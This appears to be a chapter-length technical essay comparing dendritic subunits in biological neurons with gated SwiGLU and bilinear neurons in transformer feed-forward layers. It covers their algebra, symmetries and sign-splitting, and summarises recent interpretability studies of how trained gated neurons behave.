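Much of the evidence for subunits comes from experiments that activate a few synapses in an otherwise quiet cell. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) asked how much subunits matter when hundreds of synapses are active, as in a living brain. Nobody could yet record all of a cell's inputs together with its voltage, so they used a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from the visual cortex, with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses. They adjusted the input until the voltages in the dendrites resembled recordings from living animals. They placed related inputs close together on the branches, where they set off local NMDA-driven plateaus, so subunits had a fair chance to matter.

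They then tried to predict the voltage at the cell body with simpler formulas. The simplest smoothed each input over time and added up the results. Another put this total through a single curve. The most elaborate divided the dendrites into 23 subunits in six layers, each with its own curve. They scored each formula by the share of the voltage's variance it explained in data held back from fitting. They ran similar tests on models of a CA1 cell and a granule cell, a small cell in the cerebellum.

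| Model cell | One sum for the whole cell | Several subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal | about 90% | 91.5% (23 subunits) |
| CA1 pyramidal | above 90% | above 95% (5 subunits) |
| Cerebellar granule | 95% | no gain expected |

For the layer 2/3 cell, the 22 additional subunits increased the variance explained by about one and a half percentage points. Ujfalussy and colleagues also varied how synchronous, frequent and clustered the inputs were. A purely linear sum always explained at least 80 percent of the variance, and at least 90 percent when the inputs were within the realistic range. Extra layers of subunits added no more than 2 percent.

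The same study shows that a cell's response to simple stimulation can be a poor guide to its behaviour under lifelike input. Three versions of the model cell differed only in the strength of their NMDA receptors. When the researchers activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, one version summed supralinearly, one about linearly and one sublinearly. Under lifelike input, the voltages of the supralinear and roughly linear versions were almost the same apart from a small constant offset. A fourth version matched the roughly linear one in the simple test but behaved quite differently under lifelike input, because its NMDA receptors became less responsive with repeated use.

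The voltage-sensitive channels still mattered because they made the effect of each excitatory input larger and longer lasting. This mainly changed the terms in the sum and left its overall form intact. Ujfalussy and colleagues also tried sending each input through two parallel pathways, a fast one with a time constant of about 6 milliseconds and a slow one of about 26. For this cell, adding the second time scale improved the predictions more than increasing the number of spatial subunits from one to 23.

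This evidence is not enough to dismiss subunits. The main tests used a model cell without its spike mechanism, and a high average score can hide errors at rare but important moments. Adding subunits improved the prediction of the largest voltage rises, which are the most likely to make a cell fire. In the CA1 cell, five subunits also removed much of the remaining error, which makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Poirazi and colleagues, who studied the same cell type but used different input and predicted firing rate instead of voltage.

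Still, in the layer 2/3 results, the same kind of model cell shows strong local effects when a few synapses are active but behaves almost like a single sum when hundreds are, as under normal input. Showing that subunits can compute locally is therefore not enough to show that the cell is best described in terms of them. By the economy test, one sum with one curve describes this cell's ordinary voltage better, although someone studying the largest responses might have good reason to keep the subunits.

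Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument, showing that the same dendrites can support different computations depending on where the inputs arrive and how high the cell's threshold is. With a high threshold, a cell with supralinear branches may fire only when its inputs are clustered on one branch, and a cell with sublinear branches only when they are scattered. With a lower threshold, input location does not matter in either cell. Since a branch's own operation does not determine what the cell computes, they propose the cell as the elemental computational unit.

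That is a good reason to study a branch together with its inputs and the cell's threshold, but the branch can still be a unit. A part can depend on its surroundings and still have a stable description of its own, as the branch for red apples does.

### Where the analogy with gated neurons fails

A gated neuron has two branches, the gate sum and the up sum, and both are linear functions of the whole input. A dendritic subunit receives only the synapses on its stretch of membrane, so location partly determines which inputs interact. Location has no such role in a gated neuron, because the entries of its input have no spatial arrangement.

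The branches in the two-layer model also combine differently from the two sums in a gated neuron. Each branch applies its own curve and adds the result to the total, so it can affect the cell while the others are silent. The sums in a gated neuron affect the output only through their product, so neither can act alone. In this respect the gated neuron is closer to the T4 cell, where the two factors act on one shared voltage.

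A feed-forward layer also has no counterpart to dendritic timing. It computes each token position in a single step, with no 40-millisecond window and no plateau that builds up under irregular input. Learning differs too. According to Fitch, synapses on a dendrite can strengthen or weaken without the whole cell firing, whereas backpropagation adjusts a gated neuron's gate and up vectors together, using the error at the network's output. So evidence that a dendritic branch is a useful unit is not evidence that the gate sum or the up sum is one.

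## What one gated neuron computes

To see how a gated neuron's output depends on each of its two sums, write *G* = *g·x* for the gate sum and *U* = *u·x* for the up sum. A bilinear neuron then has the activation *GU*, and a SwiGLU neuron has the activation Swish(*G*) × *U*. Neither sum includes a bias, a constant added regardless of the input. Llama, Gemma and Mistral also leave biases out of these layers, according to Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*

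### A difference of two squares

Any product of two numbers is also a difference of two squares:

*GU* = [(*G* + *U*)² − (*G* − *U*)²] / 4.

Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels *G*² and *U*² and leaves only the product. Since *G* + *U* = (*g* + *u*)*·x*, and likewise for the difference, a bilinear neuron in effect measures the input along two directions, *g* + *u* and *g* − *u*, squares both measurements and subtracts the second square from the first. A large measurement along *g* + *u* therefore raises the activation, and a large one along *g* − *u* lowers it.

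Vision researchers used part of this identity before gated transformers existed. *On multi-view feature learning* (2012) relates multiplying units to energy models, whose units add up squared filter responses. Squaring the sum of two responses gives twice their product plus the square of each, so the output of such a unit already includes a product. Subtracting (*G* − *U*)² from (*G* + *U*)² cancels the separate squares and leaves 4*GU*.

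The two directions are not unique, because dividing *G* by some number *s* and multiplying *U* by *s* leaves the product unchanged. The identity therefore also holds with *G*/*s* and *sU*. One choice of *s* makes *G*/*s* and *sU* equally long. With that choice, the two directions are perpendicular and are the eigenvectors of the neuron's table of pair weights.

The table for the earlier neuron, with gate vector (1, 2) and up vector (3, −1), gave *x₁x₂* two weights, 6 and −1. Replacing both with their average, 2.5, makes the table symmetric and, as Pearce and colleagues point out, never changes the output. The eigenvectors of a symmetric table are perpendicular directions. In terms of the input's components along them, the output is a sum of squares with no cross terms, and the weight on each square is the corresponding eigenvalue.

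Let *ĝ* and *û* be the gate and up vectors divided by their own lengths |*g*| and |*u*|, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them. The symmetric table is then

½ |*g*||*u*| (*ĝûᵀ* + *ûĝᵀ*).

Multiplying the matrix by *ĝ* + *û* gives ½|*g*||*u*|(*c* + 1) times *ĝ* + *û*. Multiplying it by *ĝ* − *û* gives ½|*g*||*u*|(*c* − 1) times *ĝ* − *û*. So both vectors are eigenvectors, with those factors as their eigenvalues. Every direction perpendicular to both has an eigenvalue of zero, because moving along it changes neither sum.

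In the example, the eigenvalues are about 4.04 and −3.04. The highest activation among inputs of length 1 is therefore about 4.04, at about (0.92, 0.38), in the direction of *ĝ* + *û*. The lowest is about −3.04, in the direction of *ĝ* − *û*. If the gate and up vectors are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign. If they are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and the neuron computes a square, like the earlier exclusive-or neuron, whose activation is (*x₁* − *x₂*)².

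The eigenvectors describe the neuron well, but the two squares are poor candidates for units smaller than the neuron. When *G* is 3 and *U* is 0, each square contributes 2.25 and they cancel, so an explanation built from the squares would have two active units when the neuron writes nothing. The network also never computes the squares separately, so a researcher cannot silence either one in an intervention test.

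### Four inputs worked through

In a simple case, the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), so the gate sum is *x₁* and the up sum is *x₂*.

| Input | (*G* + *U*)²/4 | (*G* − *U*)²/4 | Bilinear activation | Swish(*G*) | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 2.858 | 8.573 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 9 | −9 | 2.858 | −8.573 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 4 | −3 | −0.269 | −0.807 |
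| (−3, −3) | 9 | 0 | 9 | −0.142 | 0.427 |

With a gate sum of 3, the SwiGLU neuron reaches about 95 percent of the bilinear activation. Negating the input changes the sign of both sums, for example from (3, 3) to (−3, −3). The bilinear neuron's activation stays the same, but the SwiGLU neuron's drops almost to zero. A bilinear neuron therefore has two opposite regions of strong positive activation, while a SwiGLU neuron has only one.

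The third row shows the effect of the dip in Swish, which is deepest when the gate sum is near −1.28. A ReLU gate would give exactly zero there. Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating Swish as ReLU, because a weakly negative gate sum gives the activation the opposite sign to the up sum. The dip is shallow, but the up sum multiplies it, so a gate sum of −1.28 and an up sum of 20 give an activation of about −5.6.

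The neuron's activation is also not proportional to the strength of its input. Mijoski and Karbevski show that close to zero, a gated neuron is approximately a constant times *GU*. For Swish that constant is one half, so the SwiGLU activation is about half the bilinear activation near zero and approaches the full bilinear activation as the gate opens. Doubling a strong input roughly quadruples the activation, from 8.6 at (3, 3) to 35.9 at (6, 6). The activation of a GELU neuron with a single sum would only about double. Because of this difference, no bias-free SwiGLU neuron can exactly reproduce a GELU neuron, according to *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026).

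Halving both sums, from (3, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), reduces the activation to 1.8, about a fifth of its original value. If a researcher labels a neuron by its most activating texts, other texts in which the same two properties are moderately present may therefore rank far below the examples used for the label.

### Different weights for the same neuron

A gated neuron's behaviour does not fully determine its three vectors, because reversing both the up vector and the down vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The activation at (3, 3) becomes −8.573 instead of 8.573, but it multiplies the reversed down vector, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze note this symmetry, and Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves it for whole layers. The symmetry exists because the up sum doesn't pass through an activation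 function. An ordinary neuron lacks it because its only sum does pass through one, and ReLU(−*z*) is not −ReLU(*z*).

The up vector can also be multiplied by any nonzero number if the down vector is divided by the same number. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this rescaling for merging trained models. The rescaling makes the raw size of an activation a doubtful measure of importance, since doubling the up vector and halving the down vector doubles every activation of the neuron without affecting the model's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the rescaling also divides the up vector's gradient by the chosen number and multiplies the down vector's gradient by it. A ranking of neurons by the size of either gradient could therefore change even though the model computes the same function. The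 activation multiplied by the length of the down vector avoids this problem, because it measures how much the neuron writes.

By contrast, rescaling the gate vector of a SwiGLU neuron changes the function, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains, because doubling the input to Swish doesn't double the output. Doubling the gate vector in the example and halving the up vector to compensate changes the activation from 8.573 to 8.978 at (3, 3) and from −0.807 to −0.358 at (−1, 3). Exchanging the original gate and up vectors would instead change the activation at (−1, 3) to −2.858. In a bilinear neuron neither change affects the activation, so nothing in the neuron's behaviour distinguishes the gate vector from the up vector.

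The sign of an activation is therefore a convention. Sweeney argues that the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed until such conventions are fixed, because a positive intervention in one copy of a model may correspond to a negative one in an equivalent copy. Within a single published model, the stored weights fix the convention. A claim that a certain neuron "activates positively on legal texts" therefore makes sense for that model, but transferring it to another version requires first checking the signs of the up and down vectors.

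The inputs (3, 3) and (3, −3) make the neuron write in opposite directions whichever way the signs are stored, so the division of the inputs into two regions is not a convention.

### Effective encoders and sign-splitting

To describe each region by a direction, one can ask which small change in the input would affect the activation most. For a SwiGLU neuron with activation *a*, the answer is the gradient,

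∇*a* = Swish′(*G*) *U g* + Swish(*G*) *u*,

where Swish′ is the slope of the curve. When the gate sum is large, the slope is close to 1 and Swish(*G*) is close to *G*, so

∇*a* ≈ *U g* + *G u*.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, simplify the gradient for neurons whose two sums are about equal in magnitude. If both sums are positive, the gradient points along *u* + *g*. If the gate sum is positive and the up sum is negative, it points along *u* − *g*. They call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders.

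At (3, −3), moving the input along *u* − *g* raises the activation, which in the bilinear approximation brings it from −9 closer to zero. Moving along *g* − *u* makes the negative activation stronger. The effective encoder therefore identifies the right line, but the negative side of the neuron gets stronger in the direction opposite to the encoder.

For the SwiGLU neuron in the example, the exact gradient at (3, 3) is about (3.26, 2.86), less than four degrees from *u* + *g*. At (6, 1) the activation is still almost 6, but the gradient is about (1.01, 5.99), which is 35 degrees from *u* + *g* and only about 10 degrees from the up vector. A strong activation is therefore not enough to justify the approximation.

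There is some reason to expect the two sums to be similar when the neuron is most active. If the gate and up vectors are perpendicular and equally long, then among inputs of a given length, the product has the largest magnitude when the two sums have equal magnitude. The effective encoders are then the eigenvectors of the bilinear neuron, up to sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski also sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average gradient at high activations roughly matched the predicted directions.

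Even where the approximation is good, an effective encoder captures what the neuron is sensitive to but not every condition for its activation. The inputs (3, 3) and (6, 0) both measure 6 along *u* + *g*, but the neuron's activation is 8.573 at the first and zero at the second. In the difference of squares, (*G* + *U*)² is 36 for both inputs, while (*G* − *U*)² is 0 at (3, 3) and 36 at (6, 0), where it cancels the first term. An ordinary neuron that read only the direction *u* + *g* would have the same activation for both inputs.

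The formula also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the example's up vector by 10 and dividing its down vector by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, but *u* + *g* becomes (1, 10), which is almost the same direction as the up vector. In the bilinear approximation, the gradient at (3, 3) is now 30 times (1, 0) plus 3 times (0, 10), or (30, 30), which still points along (1, 1). The simplified formula fails because the up sum is now 30 while the gate sum is still 3.

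The two vectors must therefore be on a common scale before they are added. The simplest way is to divide each by its length, which gives *û* + *ĝ*. If typical inputs vary more along one vector than the other, it may be better to scale the vectors so that the two sums have similar typical sizes on real text. Shabalin and Piotrowski add the vectors as trained, and the gradients in their sample suggest that this was reasonable for those neurons. It would not be safe for a model whose weights were rescaled after training.

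In a sign-split neuron, one unit has the activation max(0, *a*) and writes along *d*. The other has the activation max(0, −*a*) and writes along −*d*. Their contributions add up exactly:

*a d* = max(0, *a*) *d* + max(0, −*a*) (−*d*).

Sign-splitting requires no training and leaves no error term, and at most one of the two units is active at a time. Negating both the up and down vectors swaps the units' names but doesn't change which inputs each responds to or what it writes, so the pair doesn't depend on the sign convention.

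Whether two units explain more than one depends on what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron's gate sum is large in texts about weather, its up sum is positive for heat and negative for cold, and its down vector promotes "sunscreen" over "scarf". In texts about weather, this neuron shifts predictions along a scale from cold to hot, and that one description covers both signs. But the algebra doesn't require the two signs to have opposite meanings. The up vector could instead separate French weather reports from recipes that mention cloudy apple juice. A single label based on positive activations would then fail the range test, and the neuron would need two descriptions.

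Splitting by sign is less useful for a bilinear neuron. Its positive unit would respond equally at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so no single direction could describe when it is active. In a SwiGLU neuron, the gate almost closes at (−3, −3), so each sign has one main region. The positive unit still responds slightly at (−3, −3), with a value of 0.427, so it is not completely confined to its main region.

### The bilinear layer inside a SwiGLU layer

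Swish has a symmetry that connects the two kinds of layer exactly, at any input strength. The logistic sigmoid satisfies sigmoid(*z*) + sigmoid(−*z*) = 1. Therefore

Swish(*z*) − Swish(−*z*) = *z* sigmoid(*z*) + *z* sigmoid(−*z*) = *z*.

Now compare a SwiGLU neuron's activation at an input *x* with its activation at −*x*, where both sums have the opposite sign. The two activations add up to

Swish(*G*) *U* + Swish(−*G*)(−*U*) = [Swish(*G*) − Swish(−*G*)] *U* = *GU*.

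In the example, 8.573 at (3, 3) and 0.427 at (−3, −3) add up to 9, the bilinear activation. Since this holds for every neuron, it also holds for the layer. If *f*(*x*) is the output of a SwiGLU layer without biases, then

*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) = Σₖ (*gₖ·x*)(*uₖ·x*) *dₖ*,

which is the output of a bilinear layer with the same gate, up and down vectors. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, state this result for half the sum and note that the identity also holds for the GELU gate used in Gemma. It holds for ReLU as well, because max(0, *z*) − max(0, −*z*) = *z*.

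Mijoski and Karbevski point out that, by the same identity, two neurons in an ordinary layer with opposite input vectors and opposite down vectors together pass a weighted sum through unchanged. Two SwiGLU neurons with opposite gate vectors, the same up vector and opposite down vectors together compute the exact product *GU*. So a SwiGLU layer can reproduce any bilinear layer if it has twice as many neurons.

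Although no single interaction matrix describes a SwiGLU output for all inputs, one fixed matrix does describe *f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) along a chosen output direction, and it comes straight from the weights. The rest of the activation takes the form

*a* = ½ *GU* + ½ *G* tanh(*G*/2) *U*,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The first term is the same at *x* and −*x*, and the second changes sign. At (3, 3) they are 4.5 and 4.073, which add up to 8.573. At (−3, −3) they are 4.5 and −4.073, and almost cancel. The gate's closing is the result of this cancellation.

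An analysis of the bilinear part alone would therefore miss about half of a strong activation and predict a substantial response where the gate is closed. The bilinear part is an average of the outputs at *x* and −*x*, but a language model processing a text uses the output at *x* and may never encounter anything like −*x*. The identity, which also requires the absence of biases, makes tensor methods for bilinear layers partly applicable to SwiGLU, but good results on the bilinear part would not show that the whole layer had been explained.

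### Whether the neurons are real parts

Although neurons' vectors can be reversed and rescaled, a SwiGLU layer generally can't be rewritten as a different set of neurons. Shi and Fu recovered the neurons of isolated SwiGLU and GEGLU layers from input-output behaviour alone, up to these symmetries and small numerical errors. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) states that the behaviour of a bias-free SwiGLU layer determines each neuron's gate vector and the product of its up and down vectors, but not the order of the neurons. There are exceptions. For example, if two neurons have the same gate vector, their up–down products can be mixed without changing the layer's output.

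By the independence test, this is strong evidence for the neuron as a unit of analysis. Two researchers who studied the same layer without seeing its weights could in principle arrive at the same neurons, though a single description may still not fit each neuron. The result determines the gate vector's direction and length, but it determines the up vector's sign and scale only together with the down vector's. One can therefore read a neuron as a channel from *u* to *d* whose strength the gate sum controls.

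Bilinear neurons can be less well determined. Suppose two of them write along the same down vector and compute *BC* and *DE*, where each letter is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their total is

*BC* + *DE* = ½ (*B* + *D*)(*C* + *E*) + ½ (*B* − *D*)(*C* − *E*),

so two quite different neurons would produce the same output for every input. No experiment on the layer's behaviour could show which pair the model contains. With a Swish gate the two pairs would generally behave differently, because the curve acts on *B* and *D* in one case and on *B* + *D* and *B* − *D* in the other.

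## What trained gated neurons respond to

The algebra does not determine how training arranges a neuron's three vectors. If the gate and up vectors point the same way, the neuron responds to one direction, and the product mainly sharpens the response. If they are perpendicular, the neuron responds to two directions, and each might need its own description. Gerstner and Schütze measured these arrangements in 12 models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

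### Three cosines and six classes

For each neuron, they computed the cosine between each pair of its gate, up and down vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The two cosines that involve the down vector compare what the neuron writes with what it reads. Reversing both the up and down vectors leaves the neuron's output unchanged but flips the sign of the gate–down cosine, so that sign has no meaning of its own. The sign of the up–down cosine is meaningful because the reversal doesn't change it.

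This gives six classes. Gerstner and Schütze treated any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. The last column gives their counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons.

| Class | Up–down | Gate–down | Effect when the gate is open | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | nonzero | adds more of the direction it reads | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | zero | strengthens whatever the up vector reads | 34.7% |
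| Depletion | negative | nonzero | removes the direction it reads | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | negative | zero | weakens whatever the up vector reads | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | zero | nonzero | adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the up sum | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | zero | zero | writes a direction it does not read | 54.6% |

Suppose a neuron's up and down vectors both stand for the next word being "review", and its gate vector stands for a verb coming next. This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When the model predicts a verb and "review" is already likely, the neuron makes "review" more likely. If "review" is unlikely instead, the up sum is negative and the neuron makes it even less likely. A conditional depletion neuron would do the reverse in both cases.

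In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 percent of neurons write to a direction they read, and so fall outside the orthogonal output class. More than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, about half of all neurons write to a direction they read. In all 12 models, the median up–down cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that the later ones clear away information that isn't needed to predict the next word. This interpretation rests on the weights alone, because they had not yet tested it by removing the neurons.

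The threshold of 0.5 is strict compared with chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But it doesn't separate the neurons into distinct groups. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters whose up–down cosine is clearly positive or negative but smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. One of the paper's examples, a conditional depletion neuron that promotes "these", has a gate–down cosine of −0.4992, and would be a depletion neuron if the threshold were 0.499. The classes are useful for comparing layers, but they describe neurons near a boundary poorly.

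### One concept, two vectors

When Gerstner and Schütze examined individual neurons, they often found that the gate and up vectors responded to the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. The cosine between the two vectors was close to zero for most neurons in every model, but this does not necessarily mean that a typical neuron combines two concepts.

This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), a concept in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.7 with each. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation wherever *x₁* is positive, which is half the plane. With perpendicular vectors, strong positive activations occur only in the quarter where *x₁* and *x₂* are both positive. The smaller region makes false alarms less likely because, if concepts overlap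 as the superposition hypothesis assumes, an unrelated concept may accidentally raise one of the sums but is less likely to raise both.

Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has nearly perpendicular gate and up vectors, with a cosine of −0.03. The words closest to its gate vector include "here" and "therein", and those closest to its up vector include "here" and "in". Gerstner and Schütze interpret both as signs that the text calls for an expression of place. The down vector promotes "there". The neuron's highest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens, 14.41, came after "here or", and the next word was "there". All three vectors concern the same small group of words even though the neuron belongs to the orthogonal output class, so perpendicular weights are weak evidence of unrelated meanings.

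For this neuron, separate labels for the gate and up vectors would be nearly identical, and neither would convey that a strong activation requires both. For a neuron like the one for verbs and "review", separate labels would be informative, because one condition opens the gate and the other determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts. Gerstner and Schütze report that many neurons double-check but don't say how many, so it is unclear which case is typical. Researchers can't tell which case applies to a given neuron from the usual list of most activating texts, because both sums are large in those texts. They would also have to look at texts where one sum is large and the other is near zero, which the list leaves out because the activation there is close to zero.

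### The neuron for "again"

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of the same model is harder to describe. Its down vector points away from "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. The up vector points roughly towards "again" and the gate vector roughly away from it, and the cosine between the two is −0.72. Its weights fit the definition of a depletion neuron. The examples show three kinds of activation.

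- Sometimes both sums are positive, although the vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The residual stream then contains evidence both for and against "again", and the neuron lowers it. The strongest such activation, 5.12, is on a full stop before "Meanwhile". The neuron may be preventing "again" from competing with words such as "meanwhile" and "instead".
- The gate sum can be positive while the up sum is negative. The stream then points away from "again", and the neuron partly cancels this. These texts have no obvious connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that overlapping concepts sometimes push the stream in this direction by accident.
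- When "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once", the gate sum is slightly negative and the up sum is positive. Swish is below zero here, so the activation is weakly negative, and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

The third kind depends entirely on the dip in Swish. With a ReLU gate, the neuron would write nothing in these texts. The neuron's class also reverses here, because a depletion neuron is now reinforcing the word it reads. Even if we split the neuron into two units by sign, it fails the range test, because the second and third kinds are both negative but occur in quite different texts.

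In most of the paper's examples, though, one sign dominates. Gerstner and Schütze give the largest positive and negative activations for six neurons, one from each class. In five of the six, one activation has more than twice the magnitude of the other, and often about six times. The sign with the larger activation was also often easier to interpret. Splitting each of these neurons by sign would produce one major unit and one minor one.

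Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they expected them to be interpretable. All six are in the last few layers and have down vectors that clearly promote or suppress a particular set of words. Gerstner and Schütze warn that their interpretations may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers, that similar weights need not mean identical concepts, and that other interpretations of the same neurons are possible. They also did not examine how neurons work together.

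### What closed gates write

Weakly negative gate values can matter collectively because most gates are closed at any given token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, counted a gate as closed when its gate sum was zero or negative. In ten models with gated layers, 62 to 83 percent of gates were closed at a typical token.

If a neuron's up and down vectors point the same way, a gate sum of 3 and an up sum of 4 give an activation of about 11.4, and the neuron strengthens the direction it reads. With a gate sum of −1 and the same up sum, the activation is about −1.1, and the neuron weakly opposes that direction. In the layers studied, between 53 and 91 percent of neurons had a down vector that pointed at least slightly along the up vector, so these small negative contributions could add up across many neurons.

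Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that they do, while studying a different question. Earlier researchers had noticed that consecutive layers of a language model partly write against each other, and proposed that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. If so, the second layer's opposition should depend on what the first layer wrote. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input with other vectors of the same size. They then measured how much each vector's presence made the second layer write against it, which they call damping.

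The second layer's opposition was mostly indiscriminate. In the nine models where layers cancelled in this test, the second layer damped the real contribution only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as a random direction. It damped the parts that worsened predictions at almost the same rate as the parts that improved them, within 2.5 percent in seven models. In all ten models, neurons with closed gates and aligned up and down vectors accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the damping. The share can exceed 100 percent because neurons with open gates and the same alignment partly offset the damping.

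Setting all closed gates in one layer to zero removed the leak. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced the damping, measured as a fraction of the previous layer's contribution, from 0.336 to −0.010. The average cosine between the two layers' contributions, measured after removing some constant components, rose from −0.184 to −0.029. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same cosine rose from −0.222 to 0.032.

In a second experiment, Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether the model would restore the damping in some other way. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the output of closed gates to zero. The damping disappeared and did not return, and the cosine ended at 0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy that had the same training with normal gates. The change raised the model's loss by 0.165 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-loss). But two control models whose loss rose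 about as much for other reasons kept the damping, so the higher loss doesn't explain why it disappeared.

The evidence is less clear for some models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set a criterion in advance for refuting their claim that the cancellation is mostly unspecific, and the models with weak cancellation met it. When they trained small models from scratch without the leak, one of four still cancelled. The pattern is reversed in a public pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters, where the version with a ReLU gate, which has no leak, comes closer to cancelling than the SwiGLU version.

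The leak also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Gerstner and Schütze found that most neurons that write to a direction they read have weights suited to strengthening it. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that most neurons write against the direction that activated them. The first result comes from weights alone, while the second comes from how a layer's output responds to a small change in its actual input, when most gates are closed. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Oh and colleagues' analysis shows that when its gate is closed, a neuron with weights suited to strengthening a direction writes against it.

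A label such as "adds more of this concept" may be right for a neuron's strong activations but have the wrong sign for most of the tokens it processes. The error is small for one neuron but matters for the total across the layer, which a circuit built from a few hundred strongly active neurons would leave out. In this respect, the leak is more a property of the layer than of any neuron in it.

Oh and colleagues also report an experiment that supports treating a neuron's input and output sides as one unit. They moved down vectors to other neurons and continued training. Each down vector changed to fit its new neuron's input side, which stayed the same.

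### The open end of the gate

For positive gate sums, Swish keeps rising as the gate sum grows. Large activations and the effective-encoder approximation both depend on this. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need it. Their layer, MemGLU, replaces Swish with a constant times tanh(*z*)/cosh(*z*), which peaks at a gate sum of about 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes, 9 million and 30 million parameters. The models in each pair had the same starting weights and saw the training data in the same order.

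The two gates performed almost equally well. MemGLU's loss was 0.11 percent lower than SwiGLU's at the smaller size and 0.12 percent higher at the larger one. Limiting large gate values in a trained SwiGLU model raised its loss by much more than either of these differences.

| Change | 9M model | 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Train with MemGLU from the start | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| Cap large gate values after training | +0.032 | +0.122 |
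| Smoothly reduce them after training | +0.093 | +0.303 |
| Remove them after training | +0.403 | +0.960 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that a model adapts during training to whichever gate it has. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the damage from removing large gate values grew with model size, so the result may not hold for large models. The comparison also changes how the gate responds to negative sums, not just positive ones. MemGLU's curve is antisymmetric, so a gate sum of −0.88 produces as large a gate value as +0.88, with the opposite sign. Swish gives only −0.26 for a sum of −0.88.

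Because of this antisymmetry, a MemGLU neuron has the same activation at an input *x* and at −*x*, just like a bilinear neuron, so splitting it by sign would be less useful than splitting a SwiGLU neuron. At least in small models, the property that makes sign-splitting useful comes from the choice of curve and isn't needed for good predictions.

Labels based on strong activations can still be useful for SwiGLU neurons, because a small share of strong activations accounts for much of what the layer writes. Only 2.7 percent of gate sums in the smaller model and 5.0 percent in the larger one were above 0.88, but these cases accounted for 49 and 55 percent of the total squared activation, respectively.

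### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Even a description limited to a unit's strong activations may have to cover several unrelated concepts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that divides such a unit into parts without changing the network's output. In language models, the paper applies the method to single entries of a feed-forward layer's output. It calls these entries neurons, but each is a weighted sum of many gated neurons' activations. The method has four steps.

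1. Find the inputs for which the output entry is highest.
2. For each of these inputs, list how much every hidden neuron contributed, which is its activation times its weight. Scale each list to the same length, so that only the pattern of contributions matters.
3. Group similar lists with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
4. Create one subunit per group. If a hidden neuron contributes much more in some groups than in the rest, its weight goes to their subunits. Otherwise, divide its weight equally among all subunits.

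Suppose an output entry is 2*h₁* + 3*h₂* + *h₃*, where *h₁* is active for dogs, *h₂* for violins and *h₃* weakly for both. The method would produce a dog subunit, 2*h₁* + 0.5*h₃*, and a violin subunit, 3*h₂* + 0.5*h₃*. Their sum always equals the original entry, so there is no error term. Unlike the subunits in a dendrite, these subunits are weighted sums with no nonlinear operation of their own.

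Bağcı and colleagues mainly tested the method on DINOv2, a vision model. One score measured the similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most. It averaged 36.2 for the original entries, 64.9 for the subunits and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder. Splitting the entries at random gave 35.7, so the improvement didn't come just from having more units. A second score measured how well a single description predicts a unit's activation across all images, including weak responses. It was 10.5 for the original entries, 34.1 for the subunits and 33.0 for the best sparse autoencoder.

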